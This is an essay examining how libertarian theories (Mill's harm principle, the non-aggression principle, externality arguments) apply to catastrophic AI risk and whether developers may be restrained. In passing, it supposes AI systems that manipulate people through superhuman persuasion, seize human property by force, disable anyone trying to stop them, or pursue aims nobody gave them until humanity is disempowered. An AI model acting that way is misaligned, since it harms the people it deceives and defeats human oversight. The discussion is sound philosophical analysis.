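# Catastrophic AI risk as harm, aggression or externality: the argument addressed to libertarians

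## The argument and the kinds of libertarian it addresses

Libertarianism is a family of political views that share a presumption against coercion. Libertarians hold that people may do as they like with their own bodies and property so long as they leave other people's alone, and that the same rule binds governments. They therefore tend to distrust regulation of new technology, including AI. Some people who fear that advanced AI could kill everyone reply that libertarians should, by their own principles, want to restrain its developers, because the developers endanger others who have not agreed to the risk or been compensated for it.

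In *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* (2023), Nate Soares argues that libertarians can want AI development stopped without making an exception to their principles. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He cites the adage that a person's right to swing a fist ends at someone else's nose. Objecting to a neighbour's punches is therefore consistent with libertarianism. In his view, AI developers gamble with everyone's lives, and telling them either to pay everyone in advance for the gamble or to stop fits libertarian principles "without any asterisks".

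Other libertarians find the argument harder to reconcile with their theory. In *The Case for Tyranny*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) wrote that until recently he had known of no very strong argument against libertarianism, but that threats to human survival now provided one, which supports "a pretty intrusive state". Huemer treats the danger as a reason to doubt libertarianism, while Soares treats it as an ordinary application of the theory. Which of them is right depends on what a libertarian means by wronging another person.

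### The argument in steps

Soares does not number his premises, but his post contains something close to this argument:

1. AI developers create a real probability of catastrophe.
2. That probability falls on people who have neither consented to it nor received payment for it.
3. To impose such a risk on people is to harm them, to commit aggression against them, or to push an uncompensated cost onto them.
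4. People may use force to stop acts of that kind, or to make whoever commits them pay.
5. So restraint of AI developers is legitimate.

Premise 3 joins three claims with an "or", and the argument can go wrong by switching between them. A libertarian may grant that AI development imposes a cost on others and still deny that a cost alone justifies force. The legal scholar Alexander Volokh (2008), in *Externalities*, reports that libertarian theory is reluctant to treat such a cost as sufficient grounds for intervention even by an ideal government, let alone a real one. It would therefore be cheating to establish only the easy version of premise 3, that the risk is a cost to others, and then go on to premise 4 as if one had established the demanding version, that the risk is aggression, which nearly every libertarian thinks people may resist by force. There are really three arguments here,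 and each has to keep its own reading of premises 3 and 4 throughout.

Critics reject different steps of the argument. The policy writer Dean Ball, who calls himself a libertarian in most ways that matter for policy, complains in Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes* that libertarians who fear a state takeover of AI have mostly denied that the catastrophic risks exist at all, which amounts to denying premise 1. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, as the magazine Noema notes, and this is evidence against that denial. James Broughel argues in *Rules for Robots*, written for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, that policy should weigh trade-offs and avoid "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs every other consideration. Published estimates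 of the probability of catastrophe range from a fraction of one percent to ten percent and more.

Premise 2, that nobody has paid the people at risk, depends on what counts as payment. A commenter on Soares's post imagined OpenAI promising to keep 10% of the universe and leave humanity the rest, then raising humanity's share to 91% when it received its bill. The extra 1% would be a gigantic payment on paper, but OpenAI would only have changed the figures in a hypothetical ledger and carried on as before. The commenter also saw a problem with refusing such promises, because requiring developers to pay in present money could rule out a project with a small chance of destroying the world and a very large chance of making it a utopia.

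The strictest believers in individual rights object to premise 3, and many of them hold that a danger must be near and definite before it wrongs anyone. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in Reason, the best-known American libertarian magazine, takes a similar view in its headline, which objects to criminalising present systems for what future ones might do. The article adds that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

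Someone who accepts that the risk is a wrong may still object to premise 4. Another of Soares's commenters explained why, saying that a hardline libertarian wants courts to enforce a short list of clear prohibitions because government power tends to expand. On this view, a rule that charges people for harm they are merely expected to cause needs an official to estimate the harm, and the official could use that discretion against all sorts of activities that ought to thrive in a free society. A third commenter said more bluntly that anyone who wants to restrict a libertarian need only say "internalize your externalities" and make up an externality.

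The conclusion is that restraint is legitimate, but it leaves open who may impose that restraint. A libertarian can therefore accept it and still oppose every bill before a legislature. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is driving decisions that make AI less transparent and more concentrated in a few hands. That is an objection to the remedies, and it could hold even if the developers were in the wrong. Even Soares, who advocates a shutdown enforced by states, would prefer a voluntary trading system that refuses to deal with anyone who will not cover the risks they create. He turns to states only because they are the institutions the world has, and he does not much expect the shutdown to work.

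### The terms

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers a very large share of humanity, up to extinction. The term doesn't cover a driverless car killing a pedestrian, because the courts still function afterwards, the family can sue, and the manufacturer can pay. Ball uses "catastrophic risks" differently, to mean extremely damaging events caused by people misusing AI, such as cyberattacks on hospitals or power plants, and he is sceptical that AI will kill everyone. A reader may therefore accept premise 1 in Ball's sense but reject it in Soares's.

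The argument is also stronger for libertarians when AI would kill people than when it would only disempower them. A commenter on Soares's post described AIs that slowly become better than people at everything, take all the jobs and outbid humans for every resource, without theft or violence. On the commenter's reading of libertarianism, the humans have simply lost a fair competition. Others in the thread disputed this, and thought that secure property rights, extended to the whole universe if necessary, would protect people well enough.

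Risk imposition is an act that raises another person's chance of suffering harm, whether or not the harm follows. An airline that flies planes over a house imposes a risk on the people asleep inside, even on nights when nothing falls. They are third parties because they neither run the airline nor accepted the risk by buying a ticket. Almost everyone tolerates this, though Soares suggests that a staunch libertarian might still charge the airline a very small amount in proportion to the danger. The example raises a difficulty for premise 3 as it stands, since a rule against all risk imposition would also forbid driving to work. Any workable version needs a threshold below which risks are allowed or a price for imposing them.

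An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it and that its price does not reflect. Soares's example is a factory that fills the neighbourhood air with lead dust. Its customers pay for the metal and the wages, but not for the harm to the child next door. To internalise that cost is to make the factory bear it, which gives the owner a reason to find another metal or contain the dust. Volokh leaves out pecuniary externalities, which are losses that occur only through prices. When newcomers bid up rents, for example, the tenants lose, but the market has worked as usual. An AI company that takes a translator's customers imposes a pecuniary loss of this kind. The argument applies only to externalities in the proper sense, such as the company putting the translator's life at risk.

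The harm principle comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). It holds that society may exercise power over an adult against his will only "to prevent harm to others"; his own good, physical or moral, is not a sufficient reason. If a man is eating himself to death, his neighbours may only plead with him, but they may make him stop burning tyres under their windows. Mill meant the rule to cover the pressure of public opinion as well as legal penalties.

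The non-aggression principle forbids anyone to initiate force, or the threat of it, against another's person or property. The economist Bryan Caplan's newsletter Bet On It traces it to the playground rule that the child who punches first is in the wrong. The child who hits back is not, and neither are two boxers, because they consented to the fight. Libertarians are distinctive in holding governments to the same rule. The philosopher Roderick Long explains in *Cato Encyclopedia Entries* that an official who forces people to do anything more than refrain from aggression commits aggression himself.

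Long identifies two differences between Mill's harm principle and the similar-sounding non-aggression principle. First, harm seems broader than aggression, since a shopkeeper who outcompetes a rival may harm the rival but commits no aggression. Second, Mill's wording does not require that the person coerced be the one causing the harm. This second difference matters a good deal for AI. A government that relied on Mill's wording alone might restrict a data centre owner who had endangered nobody, if doing so prevented harm. Under the non-aggression principle, it would first have to show that the owner was an aggressor or was party to someone else's aggression. Long is explicit that the non-aggression principle also rules out committing a little aggression now to prevent a great deal later, and gives conscription to deter an invader as an example.

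### Four audiences

Libertarians object to coercion for quite different reasons, and those reasons, more than the size of government they prefer, determine which version of the argument could persuade them. Murray Rothbard and David Friedman both wanted no state at all, but they would disagree about almost every step above.

Rothbard, an economist, was the leading natural-rights anarchist of the late twentieth century. He held that people own themselves and their justly acquired property absolutely, and that even a minimal state violates those rights when it taxes people or suppresses rival protection agencies. *The Right to Self-Defense*, the Mises Daily version of a chapter in his *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), allows defensive violence only against an actual or directly threatened invasion of person or property. If activists organise a boycott that ruins a shop, the shopkeeper may not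 use force against them, even if their motives were trivial or immoral. Of the three framings, only aggression can persuade a Rothbardian, because people can cause harm and external costs without invading anyone's rights. Even under that framing, Rothbard requires the threat to be "palpable, immediate, and direct". He would also regard a tax-funded regulator as violating rights itself, whatever the AI developers had done.

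In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick defended a minimal state, one that protects only life, liberty, property and contract, against Rothbard's kind of anarchism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* describes his rights as side-constraints, limits on what anyone may do to a person even for the sake of a greater good, so one may not kill one innocent person to stop a murderer from killing three. Appeals to the total number of lives saved therefore tend not to persuade Nozick's followers, and neither does the developer's reply that AI will benefit humanity on balance. They may be persuaded by the claim that each person exposed to the risk suffers a boundary crossing, Nozick's term for an act that enters the area another person's rights protect. Unusually for a rights theorist, Nozick allowed some crossings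 without consent if the person who crosses pays due compensation, but he thought no such compensation is possible for killing.

Consequentialist free-market economists judge institutions by their results. David Friedman, author of *The Machinery of Freedom*, is an anarchist because he thinks a society without government would work measurably better. His lecture to a Texas Libertarian Party conference, *Problems with Libertarianism* (1981), lists difficulties for libertarians who start from moral rights, including the aggressor who hides behind a human shield. Calling AI development "aggression" will do little to persuade these economists, because the label doesn't change the expected costs. A credible estimate of the externality will matter more to them, since they already count externalities. The economist Ronald Coase observed that externalities are reciprocal, since a factory's right to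 pollute harms a fishery and the fishery's right to clean water harms the factory. Before his followers agree that the developer should pay, they will also ask who can avoid the damage most cheaply and whether the remedy costs more than it saves.

Classical liberals in Mill's tradition accept a state with real duties, and the harm framing suits them naturally. The non-aggression framing may not persuade them, because they already accept taxes and public works that a strict reading of the principle forbids. Ball, who also accepts the label "classical liberal", describes the state as a tragic necessity and opposes almost all AI regulation. He makes one exception, for catastrophic misuse, partly because national defence is a main reason for having a state and partly because such disasters are "massive negative externalities" that firms have little incentive to prevent. He opposes pauses and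 bans, and instead proposes private institutions that stand between the government and the AI companies. Ball accepts a smaller danger than Soares does at premise 1 and a smaller restraint at step 5.

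## The harm principle: is being put at risk a harm?

A classical liberal who follows Mill has to settle whether AI development harms anyone before a catastrophe happens and, if it doesn't, whether anyone may interfere with it.

In the first chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill argues that power may be used over an unwilling adult only "to prevent harm to others". He adds that the conduct to be deterred must be "calculated to produce evil to some one else". In Victorian English "calculated" often meant "likely" and did not imply a plan, so Mill already had in mind harms that had not yet happened.

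Mill is more explicit in chapter 4 of *On Liberty*, where he discusses drunkenness. He thinks nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but a soldier or policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. Whenever there is "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage", to one person or to the public, he says the case leaves "the province of liberty" and belongs to morality or law. He contrasts this with "merely contingent" or "constructive" injury, which comes from conduct that breaks no specific duty to the public and doesn't perceptibly hurt any identifiable person except the agent. He thinks society can tolerate that kind of injury for the sake of freedom.

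### What makes a risk definite

Mill does not define "definite", and one could take it to mean "measured". An insurer can estimate from records of past crashes how many drivers in a thousand will crash this year. On the frequency view of probability, a risk is just a rate of this kind, so to say that a man has a 10% risk of a heart attack is to say that 10% of people relevantly like him have one. Nobody has a comparable record of what happened to civilisations that built superhuman AI. If a definite risk has to be a measured one, Mill's followers have no grounds for restraining AI developers, however alarming the arguments about AI risk are.

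Mill's examples don't support that reading, since he doesn't ask how often drunken sentries let the enemy through. The sentry differs from a drunken carpenter on his day off because particular people depend on him, he owes them a duty, and anyone can see how his condition endangers them. So "definite" seems to require identifiable victims and a describable route to the damage. AI might kill everybody, so its potential victims are easy to identify, and Mill's sentence mentions the public as well as individuals. The disagreement is about the route, which is partly a question of evidence.

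Some philosophers and lawyers also doubt that frequencies matter as much as regulators suppose. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, argued that regulating by frequencies has no moral basis and should stop. Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, treats a probability as the degree of belief that an ideal reasoner would have after learning all the relevant facts. Even an event that has never occurred can have a probability in this sense. *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* separates risk as probability from risk as normalcy, which is roughly how far events would have to stray from their normal course for the harm to follow. That distinction fits the AI dispute rather well. People who fear AI most tend to think that disaster is what would normally happen if someone built a superhuman system with present methods, while sceptics think it would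 take a string of odd events. They could disagree about this even if neither side would assign a probability to disaster.

### The sleeper who never finds out

Suppose the risk is definite enough. Does it already harm the people exposed to it? Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, considers a woman whose housemate plays one round of Russian roulette on her while she sleeps. The chamber is empty, and the housemate never does it again. If the woman found out, she might be terrified, buy a lock or move house, and those would be harms, but she never does. Philosophers call this a pure risk. Bowen takes it for granted that the housemate's act matters morally, and asks whether it matters because it harmed the woman.

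Placani's *When the Risk of Harm Harms* (2017) reports the legal philosopher Stephen Perry's view that a risk of harm may be a wrong but cannot be a harm. According to a summary in *LEX LOCI 2013* (2013), his reason is that in a deterministic world, someone with full information could tell from the start which exposures will injure a person, and an exposure that won't injure her does nothing to her health. A fully informed observer in the bedroom would have known that the sleeper was going to wake up well.

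Most of Perry's opponents use the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of harm as a setback to a legitimate interest, and look for an interest that the housemate has set back. Claire Finkelstein proposes the interest in avoiding unwanted risks. People prefer not to be in danger, and on her view whoever thwarts that preference lowers their welfare, even if no injury follows. Bowen objects that people want to avoid danger only because they want to avoid injury. A skier who hopes for snow, gets it, and then never goes skiing has gained nothing from the snow. By the same reasoning, the sleeper lost nothing by being in danger, because she wanted to avoid it only to stay unhurt, and she did.

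John Oberdiek argues that risk harms people by diminishing their autonomy, which he thinks requires an adequate range of safe options. A hidden trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even if nobody ever steps on it. This account handles traps well but works less well for the sleeper, who was not choosing between any options when the trigger clicked, and Placani points out that it also leaves out a person in a coma. AI risk is an odd case for Oberdiek because it makes every path slightly less safe, rather than making one path more dangerous than another. He could answer that a world full of traps is worse for autonomy than a world with one.

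Placani herself appeals to dignity. In her view, someone who fires at a stranger and misses has treated the stranger as a target, which damages the stranger's standing as an equal even if the stranger never learns of it. Bowen thinks exposing a person to danger is disrespectful only if there is already a duty not to do it, so the disrespect cannot explain the duty. A more immediate difficulty for AI is that Placani argues only about risks that someone imposes in pursuit of harm. Her account covers a housemate who hopes the gun will fire, but AI developers are not trying to kill anyone. She allows that reckless and negligent risks may injure dignity too, but leaves open which of them do.

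In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe rejects all three accounts on different grounds. Oberdiek judges a risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have. Rowe replies that such a risk exists only in the mind of whoever imposes it, so it cannot interfere with the victim's interests. He argues against Placani that an attacker who mistakenly loads a gun with a blank still affronts the victim's dignity, so the affront does not depend on a real chance of injury.

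Finkelstein takes risks to be objective, and Rowe asks when, on her view, the harm would occur. Suppose Beth rigs a gun to shoot Adam, who is on a park bench and knows nothing about it, if a lottery machine with twenty balls draws number 13. Until Beth switches the machine on there is no risk, and once a ball has dropped the matter is settled, so the harm would have to occur while the balls are tumbling. But if a perfect predictor could tell that 13 won't come up, a guardian of Adam's interests who knew this would not pay a penny to stop the machine. Stefánsson replies that if perfect prediction is possible, the ideal reasoner's probability for number 13 was zero all along, so Adam faced no risk and the example proves nothing. Where the best possible judgement does leave some chance, that chance is a fact about Adam's situation, much like the temperature, and it can set back his interest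 in safety without his knowing. This answer is coherent, but it makes the harm very hard to detect. Whether AI developers are harming people today would depend on the beliefs of an ideally informed reasoner, whom nobody can consult.

Bowen also has an objection that applies whatever interest one chooses. Suppose Ann has a 50% chance of getting an electric shock, Bill has a 25% chance of getting the same shock, and both get it. If the shock counts as 100 units of harm and the risk counts in proportion to its probability, Ann has suffered 150 units and Bill 125, although the same thing has happened to both. Finkelstein answers that the harm of the risk is absorbed into the harm of the shock when the shock arrives. But then the shock makes Ann only 50 units worse off and Bill 75, which is equally strange for identical shocks.

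In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou defends a view like Finkelstein's but acknowledges the dominant opinion that risk alone is not a harm. The dominant opinion looks right in the sleeper's case, because although her housemate did something terrible to her, it is hard to say how her life went any worse.

### Why Mill's principle applies anyway

Even if Perry's side is right that being put at risk is not itself a harm, this doesn't help AI developers very much, because the harm principle permits coercion to prevent harm. Someone who knocks the revolver out of the housemate's hand does so to prevent a death, and needn't believe that the sleeper has been harmed yet. In *Should market harms be an exception to the Harm Principle?*, Endörfer (2021) states the principle as giving the state a reason to interfere with conduct that is harmful "or likely to be harmful", though other considerations can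 outweigh that reason.

In chapter 5, Mill says that "damage, or probability of damage" to other people's interests can justify interference, and that anyone who sees a person evidently preparing a crime may step in beforehand. So he can't have meant the stricter reading that Bowen mentions, on which society may restrict only what would in fact have harmed someone. On that reading nobody could rightly have stopped the housemate, because the chamber was empty. Nobody could follow such a rule either, since they would need to know which chamber held the bullet.

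So a follower of Mill can drop the claim that AI development already harms everyone and say that it threatens to. But it is harder to demand payment for a threatened harm. Rowe notes that many people think a victim of wrongdoing deserves compensation only if the wrong also did harm, and that courts hearing negligence claims look for a loss. If superhuman AI arrives and all goes well, the people it endangered will have no loss to show. The harm principle therefore supports stopping developers more strongly than charging them, though Soares would prefer to charge them.

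Mill also thought that a probability of damage doesn't always justify interference, because control sometimes does more harm than the thing controlled. He thought governments were far more likely to abuse prevention than punishment, since almost any ordinary freedom makes some crime easier. His example was the sale of poisons. If people used poison only for murder, a ban would be right. But poison also has useful purposes, and a ban would burden innocent buyers as well as murderers, so Mill preferred warning labels and a register of who bought how much and why. He rejected a general requirement for a doctor's certificate as too expensive for honest buyers.

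Like poisons, AI has useful purposes, and a Millian might well begin with an equivalent of the register Mill proposed for poison sales. But that register deters murderers because a court can consult it after the murder, so it would not deter anyone from an act that left no courts.

Developers may prefer another of Mill's examples. If a man is about to cross a bridge that will certainly collapse, Mill says, a bystander with no time to warn him may pull him back. If the bridge is merely dangerous, the bystander should warn him and let him decide, since only he can judge whether the crossing is worth the risk. Mill leaves the choice to the man because he risks only himself. An AI company whose experiments could kill only its own willing staff would be in the same position, but catastrophic AI risk also falls on third parties.

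### Losing to a competitor

Mill tells society to ignore one large class of losses. He says that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment, but that the losers have no right to protection from it. Society should intervene only if the winner used "fraud or treachery, and force". Pecuniary externalities are losses of this kind, and Endörfer calls the severe ones market harms.

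He compares two cases. In the first, a drug company dumps toxic waste in a river and villagers downstream suffer liver damage. In the second, Ann, who sells apples for a living, loses all her customers when a company opens a cheap pear stall next to hers. Most people think the state should protect the villagers but not Ann, although both cases involve serious harm. The usual defence of this view appeals to efficiency. Because the drug company does not pay for the damage to the river, its drugs are too cheap and it makes too many of them. Ann's loss involves no such inefficiency, since in a perfectly competitive market shoppers gain at least as much from lower prices as sellers lose. If the state protected Ann, shoppers would lose that gain.

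Endörfer thinks this defence would excuse too many harms. Suppose a corrupt judge grants the company a right to pollute. The right is worth $500 to the company and a clean river is worth $600 to the villagers, so they pay $501 and the dumping stops. The company gains $1 from the deal and the villagers gain $99, so the result is efficient. Or suppose Alice would get $50 worth of pleasure from breaking Bob's legs, Bob values his legs at $60, and he pays her $51 to leave him alone. That is efficient too. If efficiency overrides harm, the state must keep out of both bargains, which amounts to giving up the harm principle. Anyone who thinks the state should stop Alice therefore has to admit that efficiency does not override harm, and that Ann has a claim as well. Endörfer accepts that she does, though other reasons could defeat her claim, and he does not extend it to every shopkeeper who briefly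 loses trade.

Mill could easily reply that Alice threatens force, which he had already excluded. But he would then need a reason to treat a threat so differently from ruin, and efficiency isn't one. Libertarians would appeal to property rights. Endörfer quotes an example from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which one person has a cupboard full of handmade lace to sell and another invents a machine that makes lace cheaply. The inventor has not touched the lace, and infringes no right by spoiling the market for it. Friedrich Hayek argued instead that people who have agreed to play the market game and profited from it must accept the result when they lose.

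Endörfer replies to Thomson that her defence works only if the property was justly distributed to begin with, and that we should doubt the justice of any distribution that lets Ann starve. Even Nozick's theory of property includes a version of the Lockean proviso, which limits what people may take from the common stock if doing so leaves others worse off. Many libertarians will answer that Ann's hunger is a reason for charity but gives her no claim against the pear company. Endörfer admits he has no conclusive refutation and says he wants to shift the burden of proof. In ordinary life the exception survives partly because Ann can usually find something else to sell.

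### When the competitor is better at everything

One of Soares's commenters raised a case in which AIs outcompete people at everything, without theft or violence, until humans own almost nothing and have no way to recover what they lost. This is catastrophic AI risk in the full sense, because it permanently disempowers most of humanity, but nobody commits an act that a strict libertarian could object to. On that view, people who banded together to force the AIs to pay them would be the ones in the wrong. An argument to libertarians that relies on accidents and violent takeovers therefore doesn't cover this case.

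Mill's followers can object more easily here. Mill let competitors ruin one another because open competition serves the general interest of mankind, and it would plainly not serve that interest if it left mankind with nothing. Without that reason for an exception, the harm principle would cover such an enormous loss to other people. The efficiency argument is weaker too. Ann's loss came with a gain to her former customers, but when firms run by AIs trade mostly with one another, the gains may not go to any human being. A libertarian who defends the pear company on property grounds can use neither of these points.

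Such a libertarian can say instead that secure property would protect people, since those who lose their jobs would still have what they own. A landowner can rent land to the AI firms, and people who own shares in those firms get richer as labour gets cheaper. For those who have neither, one commenter on Soares's post suggested giving every living person a tradeable share of the whole universe before the AIs arrive, while conceding that the division would be arbitrary. The proposal also fits poorly with Locke's view that people come to own unowned things by working on them, since nobody has worked on most of the universe.

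The main objection is that people would not keep what they owned. They already sign away their long-term interests to lenders and salesmen, and an AI would be a far better salesman than any human. The commenter answered that people who care about the distant future could buy from those who don't, and that the law could treat superhuman persuasion as a kind of theft. But Mill asks only that consent be "free, voluntary, and undeceived", and a sales pitch can be irresistible without containing a falsehood. A libertarian who wanted to forbid such a pitch would have to restrict honest offers between willing parties. Someone would also have to prevent the AIs from taking the property by force once they were strong enough. The commenter considered that a separate problem, but admitted to knowing no way to solve it without a guarantee about as strong as alignment, which means getting AI systems to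 reliably pursue what people want them to.

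## The non-aggression principle: when does a risk become aggression?

Mill lets society act against a likely harm before anyone has suffered it. The non-aggression principle lets it act only against someone who has used or threatened force, and a company that trains an AI model on its own computers has not used force against anyone. So a libertarian who relies on this principle can justify restraining the company only if creating the danger counts as a threat of force.

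Rothbard gave the strictest well-known answer. In the chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty* that Mises Daily reprints, he treats a direct threat of violence as equivalent to violence. A robber who shows a gun and demands a wallet has committed aggression even if he never fires. But the threat must be "palpable, immediate, and direct", which means that whoever makes it must have begun an overt act. A man who shoots a stranger for giving him an angry look is a criminal, however frightened he was. Anyone who uses defensive force has to prove that the aggression had begun, and in unclear cases Rothbard would let people go on with what they are doing.

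Rothbard feared that a looser test would excuse almost any law. American supporters of Prohibition argued that drinking made people likelier to commit crimes, so a ban on alcohol defended everyone's person and property. He answered with a parody: people who don't take vitamins are irritable, irritable people commit more crimes, and therefore the government should make everyone take vitamins. Even if each step were true, it would not follow that any particular person was about to hit anybody, and the law would mostly coerce people who never would.

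The comparison with Prohibition fits AI only in part. Prohibition restrained millions of harmless drinkers to stop a few violent ones, whereas a law against training superhuman AI would restrain the few companies whose product is the alleged danger. Still, the danger lies in the future, and Rothbard refuses to count "vague and future" threats as aggression. His test is partly a standard of evidence, but it also excludes some dangers regardless of the evidence for them.

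The classical liberal legal scholar Richard Epstein has objected to such strictness in foreign policy, arguing that if the United States acts only against direct threats, "it may be too late" (reported in Gordon 2014, *Rothbard on Self-Defense and War*). The objection is stronger for an AI that could disable anyone who tried to stop it, since nobody might be able to respond by the time it acted openly. A Rothbardian can reply that governments routinely use the same argument to justify going to war.

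### Planes, reactors and bombs

Walter Block, an economist and follower of Rothbard, has applied the principle to dangerous technologies. In *Response to J.C. Lester on David Friedman on Libertarian Theory* (2019), he holds that a plane flying over a house violates nobody's rights because it poses a risk to the people below, not a threat. He says that everything is a risk, and that even a man walking down the street might keel over and injure someone. Block would therefore not charge the airline even the token sum that Soares had in mind.

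But Block says that if the crash rate quadrupled and then quadrupled again, flying would approach or even pass a grey area where a risk turns into a threat, and courts would have to decide. This implies that probability matters. Planes kill so few people on the ground that even with sixteen times as many crashes, the danger to any one householder would be very small, far below the several percent that some people assign to an AI catastrophe, so if Block means this seriously, he has conceded a good deal to Soares.

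Block and Block (2000), in *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control*, ask whether the user of a weapon can confine its damage to guilty people. By this test, a man may keep a bazooka because he can aim it at an attacker. The law may forbid him to keep a hydrogen bomb in his basement, even if he wants it only as a work of art, because nobody could set one off in a city without killing bystanders. The same goes for a "doomsday" device that could blow up the planet.

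A nuclear power station could also kill bystanders if it blew up, but the Blocks consider it legitimate because it is not a weapon. They take the same view of aircraft and of laboratories that experiment on deadly viruses. If the law banned everything that might hurt an outsider in an accident, they say, it would have to ban baseball stadiums without roofs, because a home run can break a window.

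People living downwind of the reactor might ask why it matters to them that it isn't a weapon. The Blocks' best answer is probably that a bomb kills when it works, while a reactor kills only when it fails. By that standard advanced AI looks like a reactor, since companies build it to write software and answer questions, and a catastrophe would be a failure. However, the Blocks count kamikaze planes as weapons, and those differed from other planes mainly in what their pilots meant to do. People who fear AI expect a sufficiently capable system to pursue aims that nobody gave it, at humanity's expense, which would make it more like a kamikaze plane than a reactor.

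Even the ban on private hydrogen bombs is controversial among libertarians. The Blocks say that if subjective views count at all, those of the threatened neighbours should prevail over the owner's. Fegley and Dominiak reply in *Property Rights and Gun Control* that other people's claims to feel threatened cannot determine whether aggression has occurred. Block rejected their criticisms, and Fegley and Dominiak (2025) restated them "louder and harder" in *Reply to Block on Property Rights and Gun Control*. If they are right, the Blocks have not shown that even keeping a doomsday device is aggression. Many readers will take that as a reason to doubt the theory.

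### One bullet or five

In *Six Reasons Libertarians Should Reject the Non-Aggression Principle*, the libertarian political philosopher Matt Zwolinski questions how the principle applies to risk, using an example from David Friedman. Shooting someone in the head is clearly aggression. But what if a man puts one bullet in a six-shot revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at someone's head and pulls the trigger? What if he loads five? Drivers and pilots also impose some risk of death on strangers.

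Most people would decide which of these risks to allow by asking how likely and how bad the harm is, how much the activity matters and whether there is a safer way to do it. Zwolinski argues that an absolute ban on aggression gives those considerations no weight, so it must either permit every risk, because nothing is aggression until somebody gets hurt, or permit none. Neither rule would help Soares much. Permitting every risk would allow the revolver and let AI companies carry on until the catastrophe happens, while permitting none would forbid driving and shut down power stations as well as AI companies.

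In *Defending the Non-Aggression Principle*, George H. Smith, a libertarian historian of ideas, replies that pointing a revolver at someone's head is a threat, not merely a risk, and that the victim may defend himself before the gunman pulls the trigger, whether the gun holds five bullets, one or none. Smith puts car and plane crashes in a different category, as accidents. If a man is forced at gunpoint to walk a plank across a chasm and falls, nobody would call his death an accident, because he was on the plank under threat. As for accidents, Smith says that people who dislike the risk of driving needn't drive, and those who worry about falling planes can move somewhere safer.

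Smith's distinction works for the revolver, but not for accidents that are very likely. A machine in a neighbour's workshop might have a one in six chance, each time he runs it, of firing a bolt through the wall at the height of the bed next door. He isn't aiming it at anyone and doesn't want to hurt anybody. Smith would have to class a death as an accident, and the sleeper's remedy would be to move house. Few people would accept that, and nobody can move away from a catastrophic AI risk. A 2013 rejoinder on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, the blog Zwolinski founded, accepts Smith's distinction between a threat and a risk but still denies that the principle can be the foundation of justice.

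David Gordon gives a different reply in Mises Wire's *Zwolinski on the NAP*, where he says he thinks Zwolinski wrongly assumes that a concept has no limit unless nature fixes one. On Gordon's reading, Rothbard left the limits of harm to convention, "settled by the understanding that prevails in a society". Convention decides how much chimney smoke a householder must put up with, and it can also decide how much risk. The first part of Smith's (2013) reply similarly concedes that the amount of work needed to acquire a piece of land may vary from region to region.

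Gordon's answer is sensible for driving, which people have lived with for a century. For superhuman AI, there is no settled understanding to consult, and the people at risk belong to every society. Surprisingly, the answer could also support regulation, since on this account training such systems would become aggression if the public came to regard it as an intolerable danger. Rothbard might have disagreed. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982), he asked whether people would have to obey a tribal custom of killing everyone over six feet tall, and argued that reason should be able to overrule custom.

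Unlike the other defenders, the libertarian philosopher J. C. Lester accepts that imposing a serious risk is already aggression. *A Critical Commentary on the Zwolinski 2013 “Libertarianism and Liberty” Essays* measures that aggression roughly by the sum the victim would want before agreeing to the risk. But a ban also imposes on the people it stops, and Lester says libertarians should choose the smaller imposition when the two clash. *A Critical Commentary on Block 2011* applies this to Friedman's examples. In forced Russian roulette, practically all of the imposition falls on the victim, so there is nothing to weigh against it. Planes impose a very slight risk on the people below, but a ban on flying would impose far more on everybody else.

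Block thinks this kind of weighing abandons the theory. If punching Lester on the nose is worth $100 to Block and bothers Lester only $80 worth, Lester's own analysis seems to favour the punch. Applied to AI, Lester's rule would compare the compensation eight billion people would want for accepting the danger with what the developers and their customers would lose from a ban. That comparison might well go against the developers. But a Rothbardian would say that this is cost-benefit analysis, which the non-aggression principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

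### How much risk is too much?

If the law is to allow some risks and forbid others, somebody has to say roughly where the line falls. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction they would accept for the sake of continuing to develop AI. Häggström (2025) reports in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that Aaronson put his own at 2%, because many other things threaten to wipe humanity out and AI might save us from them. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths.

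Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, declines to name the highest probability of global catastrophe he would accept. He would tolerate 10<sup>-30</sup>, since crossing the road is probably more likely to set off a chain of events that ends in one. One in a million already troubles him, because it means 8,000 expected deaths for the sake of a single product. He gives that calculation serious weight but does not treat it as decisive, because such calculations are unreliable when they multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He thinks the present risk from AI is well into double-digit percentages, far above any limit he could accept.

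Aaronson's 2% was for AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against using such a figure as an allowance for each new model, because if it is acceptable for one release, it is presumably acceptable for the next, and for every competitor's releases too. If each release has a 2% chance of destroying humanity, given that the earlier ones did not, humanity's chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>. That is about 82% after ten releases and about 49% after 35. To keep the total risk below 2% over 35 releases, each one could carry a risk of no more than about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

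This arithmetic assumes that every release adds a new 2% risk. That is probably closer to the truth than assuming the risks have a common cause, because companies try to make each model more capable than the last. A common cause might be a 2% chance that present training methods turn deadly at a certain level of capability. The first model to reach that level would then carry nearly all the risk. The next 34 models of the same capability would add almost none, because people would already know from the first whether the methods were deadly.
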